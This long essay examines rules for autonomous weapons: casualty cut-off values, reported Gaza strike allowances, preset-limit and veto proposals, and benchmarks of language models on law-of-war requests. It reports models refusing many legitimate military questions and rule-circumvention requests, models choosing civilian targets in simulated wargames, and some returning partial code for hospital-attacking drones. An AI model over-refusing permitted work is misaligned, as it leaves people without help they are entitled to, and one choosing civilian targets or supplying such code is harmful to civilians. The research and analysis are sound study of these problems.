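Under the 2015 instruction, the analyst then compared the estimate with the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value, or NCV, a number in the rules of engagement. If the estimate was no higher than the cut-off, the commander could approve the strike. If it was higher, the request went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated the decision. In the example above, a cut-off of 2 would have let the commander bomb the headquarters by day but not by night. The cut-off covered the injured as well as the dead.

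Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, traced the cut-off to the first night of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. He told Defense Daily, a trade publication, that a Predator drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar with four men around him. Gersten believed they were bodyguards, but a military lawyer in Florida said nobody could prove it and stopped the strike. Commanders then wanted limits agreed in advance so they could answer such objections with a number. On this account, the cut-off began as a way to get strikes approved, although human-rights groups later defended it as a restraint.

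The limit was 30 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Gersten, it later varied with the target, so that Osama bin Laden would have had a value of 30 and a low-level commander typically had a value of zero. The value was also zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules were relaxed at the end of 2016. BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill* describes a military report that gave the limit for a strike at Hatra, in Iraq, as "NCV = 0" and found that the strike had violated it.

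A low cut-off did not rule out more harmful strikes. During the campaign against the Islamic State in 2015 and 2016, Gersten sometimes asked for authority to go up to 14 or 15. He said that Lloyd Austin, who then led US Central Command, agreed "100 times out of 100" and told him to use his own judgment. This suggests that the higher review added little, although officers may have asked only when they had a strong case.

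The Pentagon dropped the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily in 2021 that it had not been "either effective or useful". American forces kept the rest of the estimation method, and commanders still had to judge proportionality. Because the current instruction is classified, outsiders cannot check exactly what replaced the cut-off.

Chris Woods, then director of the monitoring group Airwars, thought the removal was a mistake. He said there was strong evidence that civilians fared better when the limit was lower. That is plausible, but armies may also set low limits in less desperate or less urban campaigns, where fewer civilians would die anyway. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch valued the number because it forced commanders to discuss civilian deaths at all. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected that a limit of zero was far stricter than the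 law required and prolonged the war, giving the Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

### A clerk and a commander

Suppose an air strike would probably kill three civilians in a neighbouring house. In one version, the target is a uniformed supply clerk working alone in an office. In the other, he is a commander radioing orders to his battalion, which is about to overrun a position held by 200 soldiers.

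Both men are combatants, so both are lawful targets. The local commander may approve either strike if the cut-off is 5, but must send both requests to a higher commander if it is zero. The result is the same for both strikes because the casualty formula has no term for military advantage.

The legal test treats them differently. Another soldier can take over the clerk's work the next morning, so three civilian deaths would very probably be excessive. Killing the commander might stop the attack and save the position, so most military lawyers would probably accept the same three deaths. But if his deputy could take over within a minute, the advantage would be much smaller, even though the commander's rank and the casualty estimate had not changed.

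A strike below the cut-off can therefore be unlawful, and one above it can be lawful. The American method allowed for this by asking separately whether the harm would be excessive. A programmer who copied only the part that is easy to compute would produce a different rule:

*Attack x if x is a lawful target and the casualty estimate is no higher than the cut-off.*

A machine with this rule and a cut-off of 5 would kill the clerk and the three people next door.

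Setting a different limit for each type of target, as Gersten described, is better because rank is some guide to military value, though a rough one. A general on leave may matter less for the next few hours than a corporal guiding artillery fire.

The cut-off was not a war crime in itself, although some critics called it one. *The Non-combatant Casualty Cut-off Value* (Graham, 2018) argued that this charge fails because a conviction under the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires a particular state of mind. The cut-off was a rule about who approves a strike, not an attack, but it gives no defence to a commander who knows that the harm will be clearly excessive and orders the strike because it falls within the cut-off.

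France's joint doctrine centre similarly described its version of the method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework" (CICDE, 2014). That distinction disappears if software may fire whenever the number is low enough, because the number then determines whether firing is allowed instead of informing a person's decision.

### The limits reported from Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, reportedly an AI system that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The investigation was based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. Two of them said that in the first weeks of the war the army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior Hamas operative whom Lavender marked, according to the text in the AI Incident Database, an archive of reports about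 harm involving AI. Dawn reported that another officer recalled a strike on a battalion commander in which "we knew that we would kill over 100 civilians".

The Guardian received the officers' accounts before publication. Its article, also in the AI Incident Database, reported that several of them said the army had pre-approved allowances for civilian deaths in strikes on certain categories of target.

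*Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), reported for The New York Times that December, describes an order that Israel's military leadership issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack. The order let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each air strike. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. Country News reported that more than 25 of them had helped to select or vet targets. According to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7, fueling high death toll*, the investigation also found that the military had relied on contested methods to estimate the risk to civilians.

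Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, gave a similar figure of about 15 civilians for a low-level Hamas member. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, said in the NZ Herald that the accepted ratio in the 2014 war was one civilian for a high-level target.

The IDF denied acting unlawfully. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), it said that it does not carry out strikes when the expected collateral damage is excessive in relation to the military advantage. It also denied using any AI system to identify terrorist operatives and called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It told the Guardian that Hamas deliberately places its fighters and equipment among civilians. It acknowledged to The New York Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but said that its forces had consistently used lawful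 means and methods.

Most of the figures come from anonymous soldiers, and outsiders cannot inspect the orders. But separate investigations found similar numbers, and the military has admitted that the rules changed, so the claim that it raised the limits sharply is well supported. How officers applied the limits is less certain. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* noted that targeting procedures are believed to have differed between sectors and commanders.

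A maximum also does not show how often officers came close to it. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* mentions the group's own count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people. The count shows that strikes on that scale were common, but not how many deaths officers had expected.

The military's defence depends on whether somebody weighed each strike. An allowance of 20 civilian deaths could be lawful as an upper limit if officers rejected most strikes near it. If they treated it as standing permission, nobody applied the legal test. One junior fighter among many thousands usually adds little to an enemy's strength, so it is very hard to see how 15 or 20 civilian deaths could routinely be proportionate to killing him.

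A limit on each strike also does not limit total civilian deaths across a campaign. Four of the six officers told the reporters that Lavender had at one stage listed as many as 37,000 men. If the army had killed all of them, and 15 civilians had died each time under an allowance of 15, about 555,000 civilians would have died, roughly a quarter of Gaza's population. Nobody proposed this, but no single strike would have exceeded the limit. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the critics Renic and Schwarz, who argue that the purpose of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement". As a list grows to include less important people, the average advantage of killing someone on it falls, so a fixed allowance becomes harder to justify.

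### Whether people can set the value in advance

Michael Schmitt, who disputed the ICRC's limits on killing combatants, thought that machines could take over part of the proportionality assessment. He and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, argued in 2013 that an autonomous weapon could estimate civilian harm much as American analysts already did. Military advantage was more difficult because it depends on the wider battle. They suggested that people could set a cautious limit in advance for each type of target, and adjust it as the situation changed. The rule would then be:

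*Attack x only if the casualty estimate is no higher than L, the limit that a person has set for targets of x's type.*

Noel Sharkey, the computer scientist who opposed Arkin's project, called choosing a weapon that reduces civilian harm the easy problem. The weapon search in Arkin's governor attempted to do this. For Sharkey, the hard problem was deciding whether the remaining harm is worth inflicting, and he knew of no metric for that. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that this decision requires a reasonable commander's judgment in each case, and that no programmer could foresee all the cases.

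People have no metric for "excessive" either, so the lack of one cannot be the whole objection to machines. The law requires commanders to make a reasonable judgment, and under Schmitt and Thurnher's proposal a person would still make one, but earlier and about a type of target rather than the one the drone eventually finds. The proposal's merit therefore depends on how sound that judgment still is when the drone arrives.

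Even the estimate of civilian harm is less reliable than the formula suggests. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for the 2003 invasion, told Defense Daily that his team had used historical census figures to estimate how many people were in a building. He said the Pentagon never checked its predicted deaths against the actual ones, because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. The Pentagon replied that it regularly updated its method, but that statistics on how well a single tool worked were generally impractical. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said that predictions and outcomes did differ. Engineers who automated the method would have no good way to measure their machine's errors without comparing predicted and actual deaths.

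An American strike in Mosul on 17 March 2017 shows how large an error can be. The bomb killed two Islamic State snipers on the second floor of a building, but it also set off explosives that the group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had kept drones from filming the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would not have approved it if he had known. A machine using the same information and formula would have had no reason to hold fire, because the information did not include the civilians and the formula ignores secondary explosions.

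Suppose the harm estimate is perfect. An enemy battery of six guns is shelling a bridge that a brigade needs for its retreat. At noon a commander sends six drones, one for each gun, and sets L at 3 because he has judged that destroying a gun is worth up to three civilian casualties while the brigade is crossing. The drones have no radio link and need 30 minutes to arrive.

| What happens before 12.30 | What a fresh judgment would allow per gun | What the drone does |
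|---|---|---|
| The brigade is still crossing under fire | Up to 3 | Attacks if it expects 3 or fewer |
| The brigade has finished crossing | Perhaps 1 | Attacks if it expects 3 or fewer |
| The crew has abandoned a wrecked gun | 0 | Attacks if it mistakes the wreck for a working gun and expects 3 or fewer |
| The shelling traps the brigade on the near bank | Perhaps 6 | Holds fire if it expects 4 or more |

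In the last row, the limit is too low and the commander misses a lawful attack, so his own soldiers may die. In the two middle rows it is too high, and the drone may kill people for an advantage that has mostly or entirely disappeared. Only the second kind of error breaks the rule of proportionality, so a cautious commander would set L low, perhaps at 1 instead of 3, and program it to fall to zero after a fixed time, perhaps at 12.40. He would have to set it lower for longer flights, and if the flight were long enough, the drones would hardly be worth sending.

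Each of the six drones is allowed to cause up to three casualties, so together they could cause 18, and the commander has not yet asked whether silencing the battery justifies that many. Several states declared when they joined Additional Protocol I that they would judge military advantage by the attack as a whole, so it would be odd to judge the harm one drone at a time. If he thinks silencing the battery justifies only six casualties, he can give each drone a limit of one. But then a drone has to turn away if its estimate is two, even if the estimates for the other five are zero. Drones that shared a running total could avoid this, but they would need the radio link that the enemy is jamming.

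The estimate of harm also goes out of date. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call collateral damage estimates "perishable", and a refined estimate is valid only while someone keeps the target identified and watches how civilians move around it. When a drone arrives, its camera can show how many people are in the street, but not how many are in a cellar or whether the brigade has crossed the river.

Setting a value in advance is therefore defensible for a short attack on a target whose importance is unlikely to change, such as a missile launcher in open country. It is much harder to defend for a weapon that patrols a town for hours in search of people. A radio link would let the commander revise L as the battle changed, but if he has time to do that for each target, he also has time to decide on the strike himself.

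## Machines designed to refuse, from minimal ethical AI to language models

A commander who sets a casualty limit in advance hands a machine part of a judgment that the law expects him to make. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, proposed a much smaller role for the machine. People would still choose the targets, and the weapon's only role would be to break off an attack if it detected something it should not hit. Galliott and Scholz called this minimally-just autonomy, or MinAI, also known as minimal ethical AI.

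### A veto inside the weapon

A MinAI weapon receives its target from outside, as a guided missile does today. On the way, its software checks the target area against a short, hard-coded list. The list covers protective symbols such as the red cross, protected places such as hospitals and religious sites, signs of surrender (including radio beacons), and people who are hors de combat. If one of these unexpectedly appears, the weapon disobeys its order, switches to a failsafe that its designers have chosen, and logs the event for later review. In short:

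*Carry out the ordered attack unless something protected appears that the order did not anticipate.*

Suppose a missile is flying towards an ammunition truck in a car park when an ambulance marked with a red crescent pulls up beside it. An ordinary missile would hit the truck and probably kill the ambulance crew, but a MinAI missile would turn away if it had somewhere safe to come down. The law would not always require this, because the ambulance is not the target and the harm to its crew might not be excessive. The veto replaces the judgment about excessive harm with a flat prohibition, which is much easier to program.

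Ronald Arkin's ethical governor needs far more information about the target and the available weapons than a minimal ethical AI (MinAI) weapon does. Galliott and Scholz considered it the most advanced attempt at a "maximally-just" machine, and thought such machines prone to error because they have to interpret so much. A MinAI weapon looks for symbols that people designed to be easy to recognise and can check a hospital's position against a map, but it doesn't have to decide whether a man is a farmer or a fighter.

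Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) argued in *The Future of War* that sufficiently advanced weapons, with the law of war and the rules of engagement in their code, should replace human soldiers altogether. They set aside the question of whether anyone could build such weapons. Galliott and Scholz, by contrast, wanted something that armies could start testing with existing technology.

Arkin's governor, like MinAI, can veto an attack but cannot start one. The two differ more in where the proposed attack comes from. The governor checks proposals from a robot's control software, so if it wrongly approves one, a person may never have looked at that target. A MinAI weapon checks a target that people have already examined. If its software misses a red cross, the result is the same as with an ordinary missile, and if it detects one that isn't there, a lawful attack fails.

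A MinAI weapon could therefore improve on existing weapons even if it caught only half of the protected sites in its path, provided its users kept checking targets as carefully as before. Suppose careful staff mistakenly let through 10 strikes on protected sites in every 1,000 strikes. A veto that catches half of them leaves five. If the staff come to rely on the veto and let 20 through, it leaves 10, the same number as careful staff let through without it.

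### False emblems and approved mistakes

An enemy who learns about the veto can paint a red cross on an ammunition depot to protect it. Galliott and Scholz call this perfidy, although the enemy is not using the deception to attack anyone. Article 38 of Additional Protocol I, which is separate from the article on perfidy, forbids misuse of the emblem in general, but some armies will misuse it anyway.

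Galliott and Scholz answer that the weapon reacts only to *unexpected* protected objects. If planners have seen the emblem, checked with the Red Cross and concluded that it is false, they can approve the target and the weapon will ignore the emblem. A red cross is also conspicuous, so surveillance aircraft might detect new ones and report them for checking.

This creates another problem, because if the planners wrongly conclude that a real hospital's emblem is false, the weapon will ignore that emblem too. Lin and colleagues had expected robots to refuse illegal orders. MinAI leaves a serious gap here, because the weapon will carry out an illegal order as long as the person who gave it knew what was at the target. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, told a Red Cross conference that some of the most shocking AI-enabled harms to civilians in current conflicts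 were arguably planned meticulously by people, and that the AI had done exactly what they asked.

Disguises that fool software but not people are harder to deal with. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which researchers put marks resembling wear and tear on stop signs, and image-recognition software classified every one as a speed-limit sign. A second team showed the same signs to a detector, which has to find an object in a scene before labelling it, and the detector recognised all of them. Galliott and Scholz thought a disguise was unlikely to work from every angle, at every distance and in every light, but wanted more research.

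They also worried that someone might paint a red cross that only a weapon could detect. The rule about unexpected objects would make this trick more effective. Planners cannot approve a symbol they cannot see, so the hidden cross would stop every attack. Galliott and Scholz proposed publishing the software and its training images so that researchers everywhere could find and fix such weaknesses, though an enemy could use the same material to practise such tricks.

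Even if the recognition worked perfectly, the veto would leave out most of the law of war. Most civilians carry no emblem, and neither did the three people who died in Zaporizhzhia. Galliott and Scholz suggest that AI might prevent tragedies such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. But a passenger train has no protective symbol and isn't surrendering, so the designers would have to add trains to the list. They would presumably want to add buses and crowds too, and each addition would bring the weapon closer to the recognition problems it was supposed to avoid. However long the list, people would still have to decide whether the target was lawful and the expected harm proportionate.

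These points should temper expectations of MinAI, but they are weak arguments against installing it. Galliott and Scholz wanted the capability to become a recommended standard in the legal reviews that Article 36 requires for new weapons. Conroy told the Red Cross conference that it was technically possible for autonomy to improve compliance, and that she was concerned about the lack of investment and interest in controls that would make a real difference.

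### Requests to break the law of war

Large language models, the programs behind widely used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text in reply to text. Their developers did not design them as weapons, but they train them to refuse requests that seem dangerous. Armed forces want them mainly for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists several American projects, including Thunderforge, which is meant to draft operations plans and test them in simulated wargames.

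Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, tested whether language models would help a user break the law of war. They wrote 322 short requests that violated the 161 customary rules identified by the ICRC. One asked how to disguise combatants as civilians, and another asked which tactics would best terrorise a local population into submission. They put each request to eight models, without follow-up, and had three other language models vote on whether the model had refused.

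All eight models refused most of the requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused every one, o3-mini refused 99.1 percent, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each refused 98.8 percent. Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 refused between 93 and 95 percent. Mistral Large had the lowest rate, 88.8 percent, answering 36 of the 322 requests. The models were much less consistent about giving reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave one in about 80 percent of cases and o3-mini in about 8 percent.

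These results are good, but the test was easy because the requests were openly illegal. When Mavi and colleagues asked for drone software that would attack hospitals, some models objected but still returned part of the code. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which considers whether AI systems could be made to obey the law, called the refusals encouraging but "fragile", because there was no guarantee that they would persist in long exchanges or when a system acts largely on its own.

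Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, one model played all six countries in an air conflict for 14 turns. Each country could choose three actions per turn from a menu of 30, which ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian targets, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

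Gemini attacked at least one civilian target in 16.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third, and Llama in 66.7 percent. GPT-4o had refused all but four of Mavi and colleagues' requests, so a model can refuse an openly illegal request and still choose an illegal target from a list.

The models still struck civilian targets far less often than random choice would have. If every country used all its actions, each run had 252 of them (6 × 14 × 3), and picking at random would have produced about 42 civilian strikes. Llama averaged 3.5, GPT-4o 1.5 and Gemini 0.9. But over a long crisis, a small chance of a war crime at each step adds up. The strikes also became more harmful. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target a casualty value based on past attacks, such as 5 for a bridge and 210 for a hospital. The average value of the targets the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four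 turns to 27.7 in the last five.

Drinkall points out that including so many strikes on the menu may have encouraged aggression, and that he had no human players for comparison. The models in both studies are also old. The results are better evidence about the two testing methods than about what a current model would do.

### Refusing and complying

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured both refusal and compliance with the law of war in newer models. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed, and asked nine models for a course of action. Military lawyers turned the legal principles into checklists, which three language models used to judge the answers.

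| Model | Decisions that complied with the law of war | Scenarios refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 10.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 0.7% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Refusal and compliance rates have a correlation of about 0.7 across the nine models, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that refusal was completely decoupled from compliance is too strong. The correlation is mainly due to the three smallest models, which rarely refused and rarely complied. But among the three models at the top of the table, the one that refused least complied most.

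The regional pattern of refusals supports their conclusion better. The three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none of the nine models refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence and the legal problems were much the same. The sensitivity of the subject, rather than a breach of the law, seems to have triggered the refusals.

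Attacks on protected sites made up 27 percent of the violations, and a MinAI weapon's simple veto might have prevented some of them. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent, and a list of emblems would not have helped prevent it.

The small models matter because a drone with no radio link cannot use a large model in a data centre. It has to run one on board, and engineers often compress models to fit them on small computers. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama 3.2 3B from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, its compliance fell from 31.0 to 7.5 percent, and it still took an average of 17 seconds to reach a decision.

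These figures warrant caution because three of the tested models also served as judges, and the stated test dates, in January and February 2026, are earlier than GPT-5.4 Pro's release. The gap between large and small models is probably too wide for either problem to explain, but the order of the top three may not be reliable.

### Lawful requests that models refuse

A model can also get a perfect score for refusing unlawful requests by refusing everything. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused all of Mavi and colleagues' illegal requests but answered only 65.5 percent of the harmless ones. If one request in 100 were illegal, about 97 percent of its refusals would be of harmless requests, and a staff officer would soon stop taking them seriously. Mavi and colleagues then gave the model a standing instruction describing what the law prohibits and requires. With it, the model answered 94.4 percent of the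 harmless requests and gave a reasoned refusal to 98.5 percent of the illegal ones. At least for this model, telling it the law worked better than relying on a general tendency to avoid harm.

In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) at EdgeRunner AI, a company that makes military models, studied military questions that they considered legitimate. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions of a kind that soldiers ask and that a model might treat as unsafe.

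The 31 public models answered between 1.5 percent (GPT-5 Nano) and 66.7 percent (DeepSeek R1) of the questions. Claude 4.5 Opus answered 39.2 percent and GPT-5.2 4.2 percent. The models refused most of the unanswered questions outright and gave evasive or blank replies to the others. These rates do not measure how often the models would refuse a soldier's everyday questions, because the veterans chose questions likely to cause trouble. The questions are also private, so most outsiders cannot check that all of them were legitimate.

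FitzGerald and colleagues want military models that never refuse. Their test counts every refusal as a failure, so it cannot distinguish a model that understands the law of war from one that would help with anything. A model that never refused would get the worst possible score on Mavi and colleagues' test.

A model that refuses a lawful question because it involves violence behaves rather like a robot under Asimov's First Law, which would refuse lawful attacks as well as unlawful ones. Pattison and Manuali (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found a similar pattern outside the military. They asked 18 versions of language models for help in getting round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed without authority, or that had a justified exception. The models refused 75.4 percent of the time. In 57.5 percent of cases they discussed the reasons against following the rule, but they often refused anyway.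 Better legal knowledge alone may therefore not stop a model from refusing lawful requests.

Refusing is also a less safe default for a language model that gives advice than holding fire is for an armed robot. A soldier who asks how insurgents hide roadside bombs may be about to drive down a road and could die if the model refuses to answer. This resembles the problem with the inaction clause in Asimov's First Law. A model that refuses to help plan an unlawful attack may not prevent it, because the officer can plan it himself.

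### DARPA's attempt to measure ethical difficulty

A score of 99 percent on openly illegal requests is hard to compare with one of 92 percent on battlefield dilemmas, because there is no common scale of difficulty. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, set up the Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) programme to create one. In December 2024 DARPA announced contracts with seven organisations, including Lockheed Martin, RTX and the University of New South Wales.

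The programme's contractors are supposed to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. The programme does not build weapons or the software that controls them. The contractors are to build simulations in which they can vary a scenario to make it gradually harder. A tank alone in a desert would be near the easy end. The task would be harder if the tank were beside a school, or if its crew were climbing out with their hands half raised.

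A system could then have a known limit, and a commander could keep it away from tasks above that limit. This would be a big improvement on a single accuracy figure. But a task can be difficult in more than one way. Telling a paratrooper from a pilot who has bailed out is legally simple but very hard to do with a camera. Weighing three civilian deaths against the death of a battalion commander is hard even with perfect information. A single difficulty rating would hide this difference, and a system might do one task well and the other badly.

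DARPA took the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI as its guide to what counts as ethical. They require systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. These principles mostly concern sound engineering and management, and a system could satisfy them while following bad rules of engagement. CoVar, one of the contractors, said it would represent both the scenario and the commander's intent as a network of linked facts that people and machines could read. DARPA's announcement described the programme's aims but contained no measurements.

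### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and the US defence department fell out over who should decide when an AI system is reliable enough for a weapon. According to Drinkall's list of contracts, the department had hired Anthropic, Google and xAI in July 2025 to develop AI agents for military work, a month after hiring OpenAI. Anthropic supported most military uses of Claude but excluded fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their systems.

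Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, but he did not object to autonomous weapons in principle. Opinio Juris' *(Ir-)Responsible by Design?* (2026) noted that the company accepted that such weapons might prove "critical for national defense" and presented its limits as a way to keep them within what was technically safe and reliable.

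The department replied that it had no interest in weapons that operated without human involvement, and it already had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. It objected to letting a private company dictate its operational decisions. A supplier that can forbid one lawful use might forbid another during a war.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. The department did so in early March, and Anthropic sued. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated unlawfully against the company for speaking out. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation, made under a different law, while it considered the case. After these rulings, Anthropic was still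 excluded from Pentagon contracts in April 2026, but other agencies could keep using its models.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful uses but bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI therefore relied on existing rules, while Anthropic wanted to add its own limit to them.

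Both sides had a reasonable argument. Elected governments, not companies, should normally decide how a country fights. But a contract allowing "any lawful use" doesn't settle whether a model is reliable enough, because whether a use is lawful depends partly on reliability. If a model often mistakes civilians for combatants, using it to choose targets in a town may break the rule of distinction, even if the contract allows it. Under the department's terms, the department would judge whether its own weapons met that rule. Published tests such as Li and colleagues' support Amodei's view of the current technology, but they don't show that a supplier should have the final say.

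Unlike a contractual limit, which binds people, a trained refusal changes how the model behaves. Tech Policy Press' *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* suggested instilling a resistance to violence in the models themselves, because governments can seize the property of companies that object. In this case the government stopped buying instead, but a company's refusal protects nobody if a competitor supplies the same thing. Outsiders would also find a built-in refusal hard to check. Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) pointed out that outsiders cannot easily tell whether safeguards work or exist mainly on paper unless companies reveal how they train their systems and how someone could override the safeguards.

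A model may also be unable to detect that it is part of a weapon. If one program prompts it to list the people in a photograph, a second program ranks them and a third fires, the model has received only a request to describe a picture.

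## Robots that may attack weapons but not people, from a 2006 proposal to the Geneva talks

Designers who do not trust a machine to decide which people to spare can forbid it to aim at people at all. John Canning, a chief engineer at the US Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, Virginia, proposed such a rule for American military robots in *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006). He wanted robots to find and destroy the enemy's weapons by themselves, but to attack a person only when a human operator was controlling them. A "dial-a-level" setting would switch a robot between these modes. The Register (2007), a technology news site, quoted Canning's summary, "Let machines target other machines, and let men target men," and contrasted the idea with Asimov's laws, which the site considered too restrictive for war robots.

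Canning's motives were partly economic. Armies kept an operator for each armed robot to prevent accidental killings, which made large numbers of robots too expensive. He thought robots that attacked only weapons could do without constant operators and might also face weaker political and legal objections. He also hoped to disarm enemies without killing them. A robot would warn a soldier through a loudspeaker or drive him off with a non-lethal device, then destroy the weapon he left behind.

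Canning argued that American forces already had weapons that attacked "the bow, or the arrow, but not the archer". His examples included Patriot and the CAPTOR mine. The mine, in service from 1979 to 2000, listened for submarines, ignored surface ships and launched a homing torpedo at any submarine it detected. He accepted that such attacks might kill people as a secondary consequence.

He also pointed out that anti-personnel landmines had provoked a huge international debate and anti-tank mines had not. He attributed this to anti-personnel mines remaining lethal for decades, but anti-tank mines can last just as long. The way the mines are triggered explains the difference better, and it supports his proposal. An anti-tank mine usually needs the weight of a vehicle to go off, so a child can usually walk over one safely, though a school bus can set it off.

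Canning's rule restores part of Asimov's First Law. For a robot without an operator, it replaces the ban on harming people with a weaker one:

*If x is human, do not aim at x.*

Both rules protect enemy soldiers as well as civilians, so a robot following either does not have to tell a fighter from a civilian. But Canning's robot may attack an object even when its users expect the attack to kill people. Canning was proposing a policy stricter than the law of war, as rules of engagement often are. He quoted an Air Force lawyer, Major R. Craig Burton, who said that troops could often target either a gunman or his gun and that "legally there's no difference".

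### A rifle, a tank and a radar

Suppose a soldier is walking with a rifle across his chest. Canning's robot may attack the rifle but not the soldier, so it tells him to put the rifle down. If he does, the robot can destroy the rifle and let him live, but Canning expected him to die if he keeps it. Even a very accurate gun scatters its shots over about 6 centimetres at 200 metres, and the soldier's hands are on the rifle and his lungs are behind it. An order to shoot the rifle is in practice an order to shoot the man, so the robot's users could hardly claim they intended only to damage his equipment.

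Canning's plans for protecting the robot further blur the distinction between attacking weapons and attacking people. He considered hostile intent established if someone fired at the robot, and he wanted it to "kill the source", which for a rifle shot is a rifle with a person holding it.

The robot would also have to work out whose rifle it was, because hunters and medics carry rifles too. A soldier may even surrender by holding his rifle above his head. So a rule meant to avoid judgments about people still requires them when a person carries the weapon.

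A crewed tank suits the rule much better, because civilians hardly ever drive tanks, and a tank's size, shape and heat are easier to recognise than a person's status. Canning's rule allows a robot to destroy the tank even though this may kill three or four people, which the First Law would forbid. It seems odd that the robot may kill a tank's crew but must spare a lone sentry. The best defence is that the robot is less likely to make a mistake about the tank, not that the crew's lives matter less.

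But a tank crew can surrender too, for instance by turning the gun to the rear and waving a white cloth from a hatch. Software that looks for tanks may detect only the tank. If the crew climb out, the robot may still attack the empty tank, because the enemy could use it again, and the explosion may kill the crew standing beside it.

Suppose the enemy has put a military radar on a hospital roof, and a munition is circling nearby in search of radar signals. Attacking the radar satisfies Canning's rule, because the radar is a lawful target and nobody is aiming at a person, but the attack could harm the patients below. The enemy has broken the law by using the hospital this way, and the hospital can lose its special protection. The attacker must still warn the enemy first, normally allow a reasonable time to remove the radar, and then consider whether the harm to patients would be excessive.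 A munition that detects only the signal has no information about the patients or the warning. Canning's rule does not protect the patients, because it restricts only what the robot may target. The First Law would have protected them if the robot knew they were there.

### The ICRC's two bans

Like Canning's, the ICRC's proposal rules out people as targets, but it adds limits meant to protect people near the target. The ICRC set out its position in 2021 and restated the main points in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. For all others, it wants limits on the type of target, the area and duration of an attack, and the number of attacks, along with human supervision and a way to intervene.

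Under the wording it proposed in August 2026, states could not develop or use an autonomous weapon that is triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person or that has a target profile representing a person. This would rule out the Korean sentry gun's reported automatic mode. It would probably also rule out Canning's attack on a rifle in someone's hands, because a profile for a carried rifle is very close to a profile for the person carrying it. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants a ban that applies whether a weapon targets people "by design or in practice". That would make it harder to avoid the ban by describing the target as equipment.

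The ICRC would limit the remaining weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. This would exclude objects that become military objectives only through their location, purpose or use, because their status can change quickly. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to carrying civilians before the weapon strikes. The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was not military by nature, so this limit would have ruled out sending an autonomous drone there, however well its software worked.

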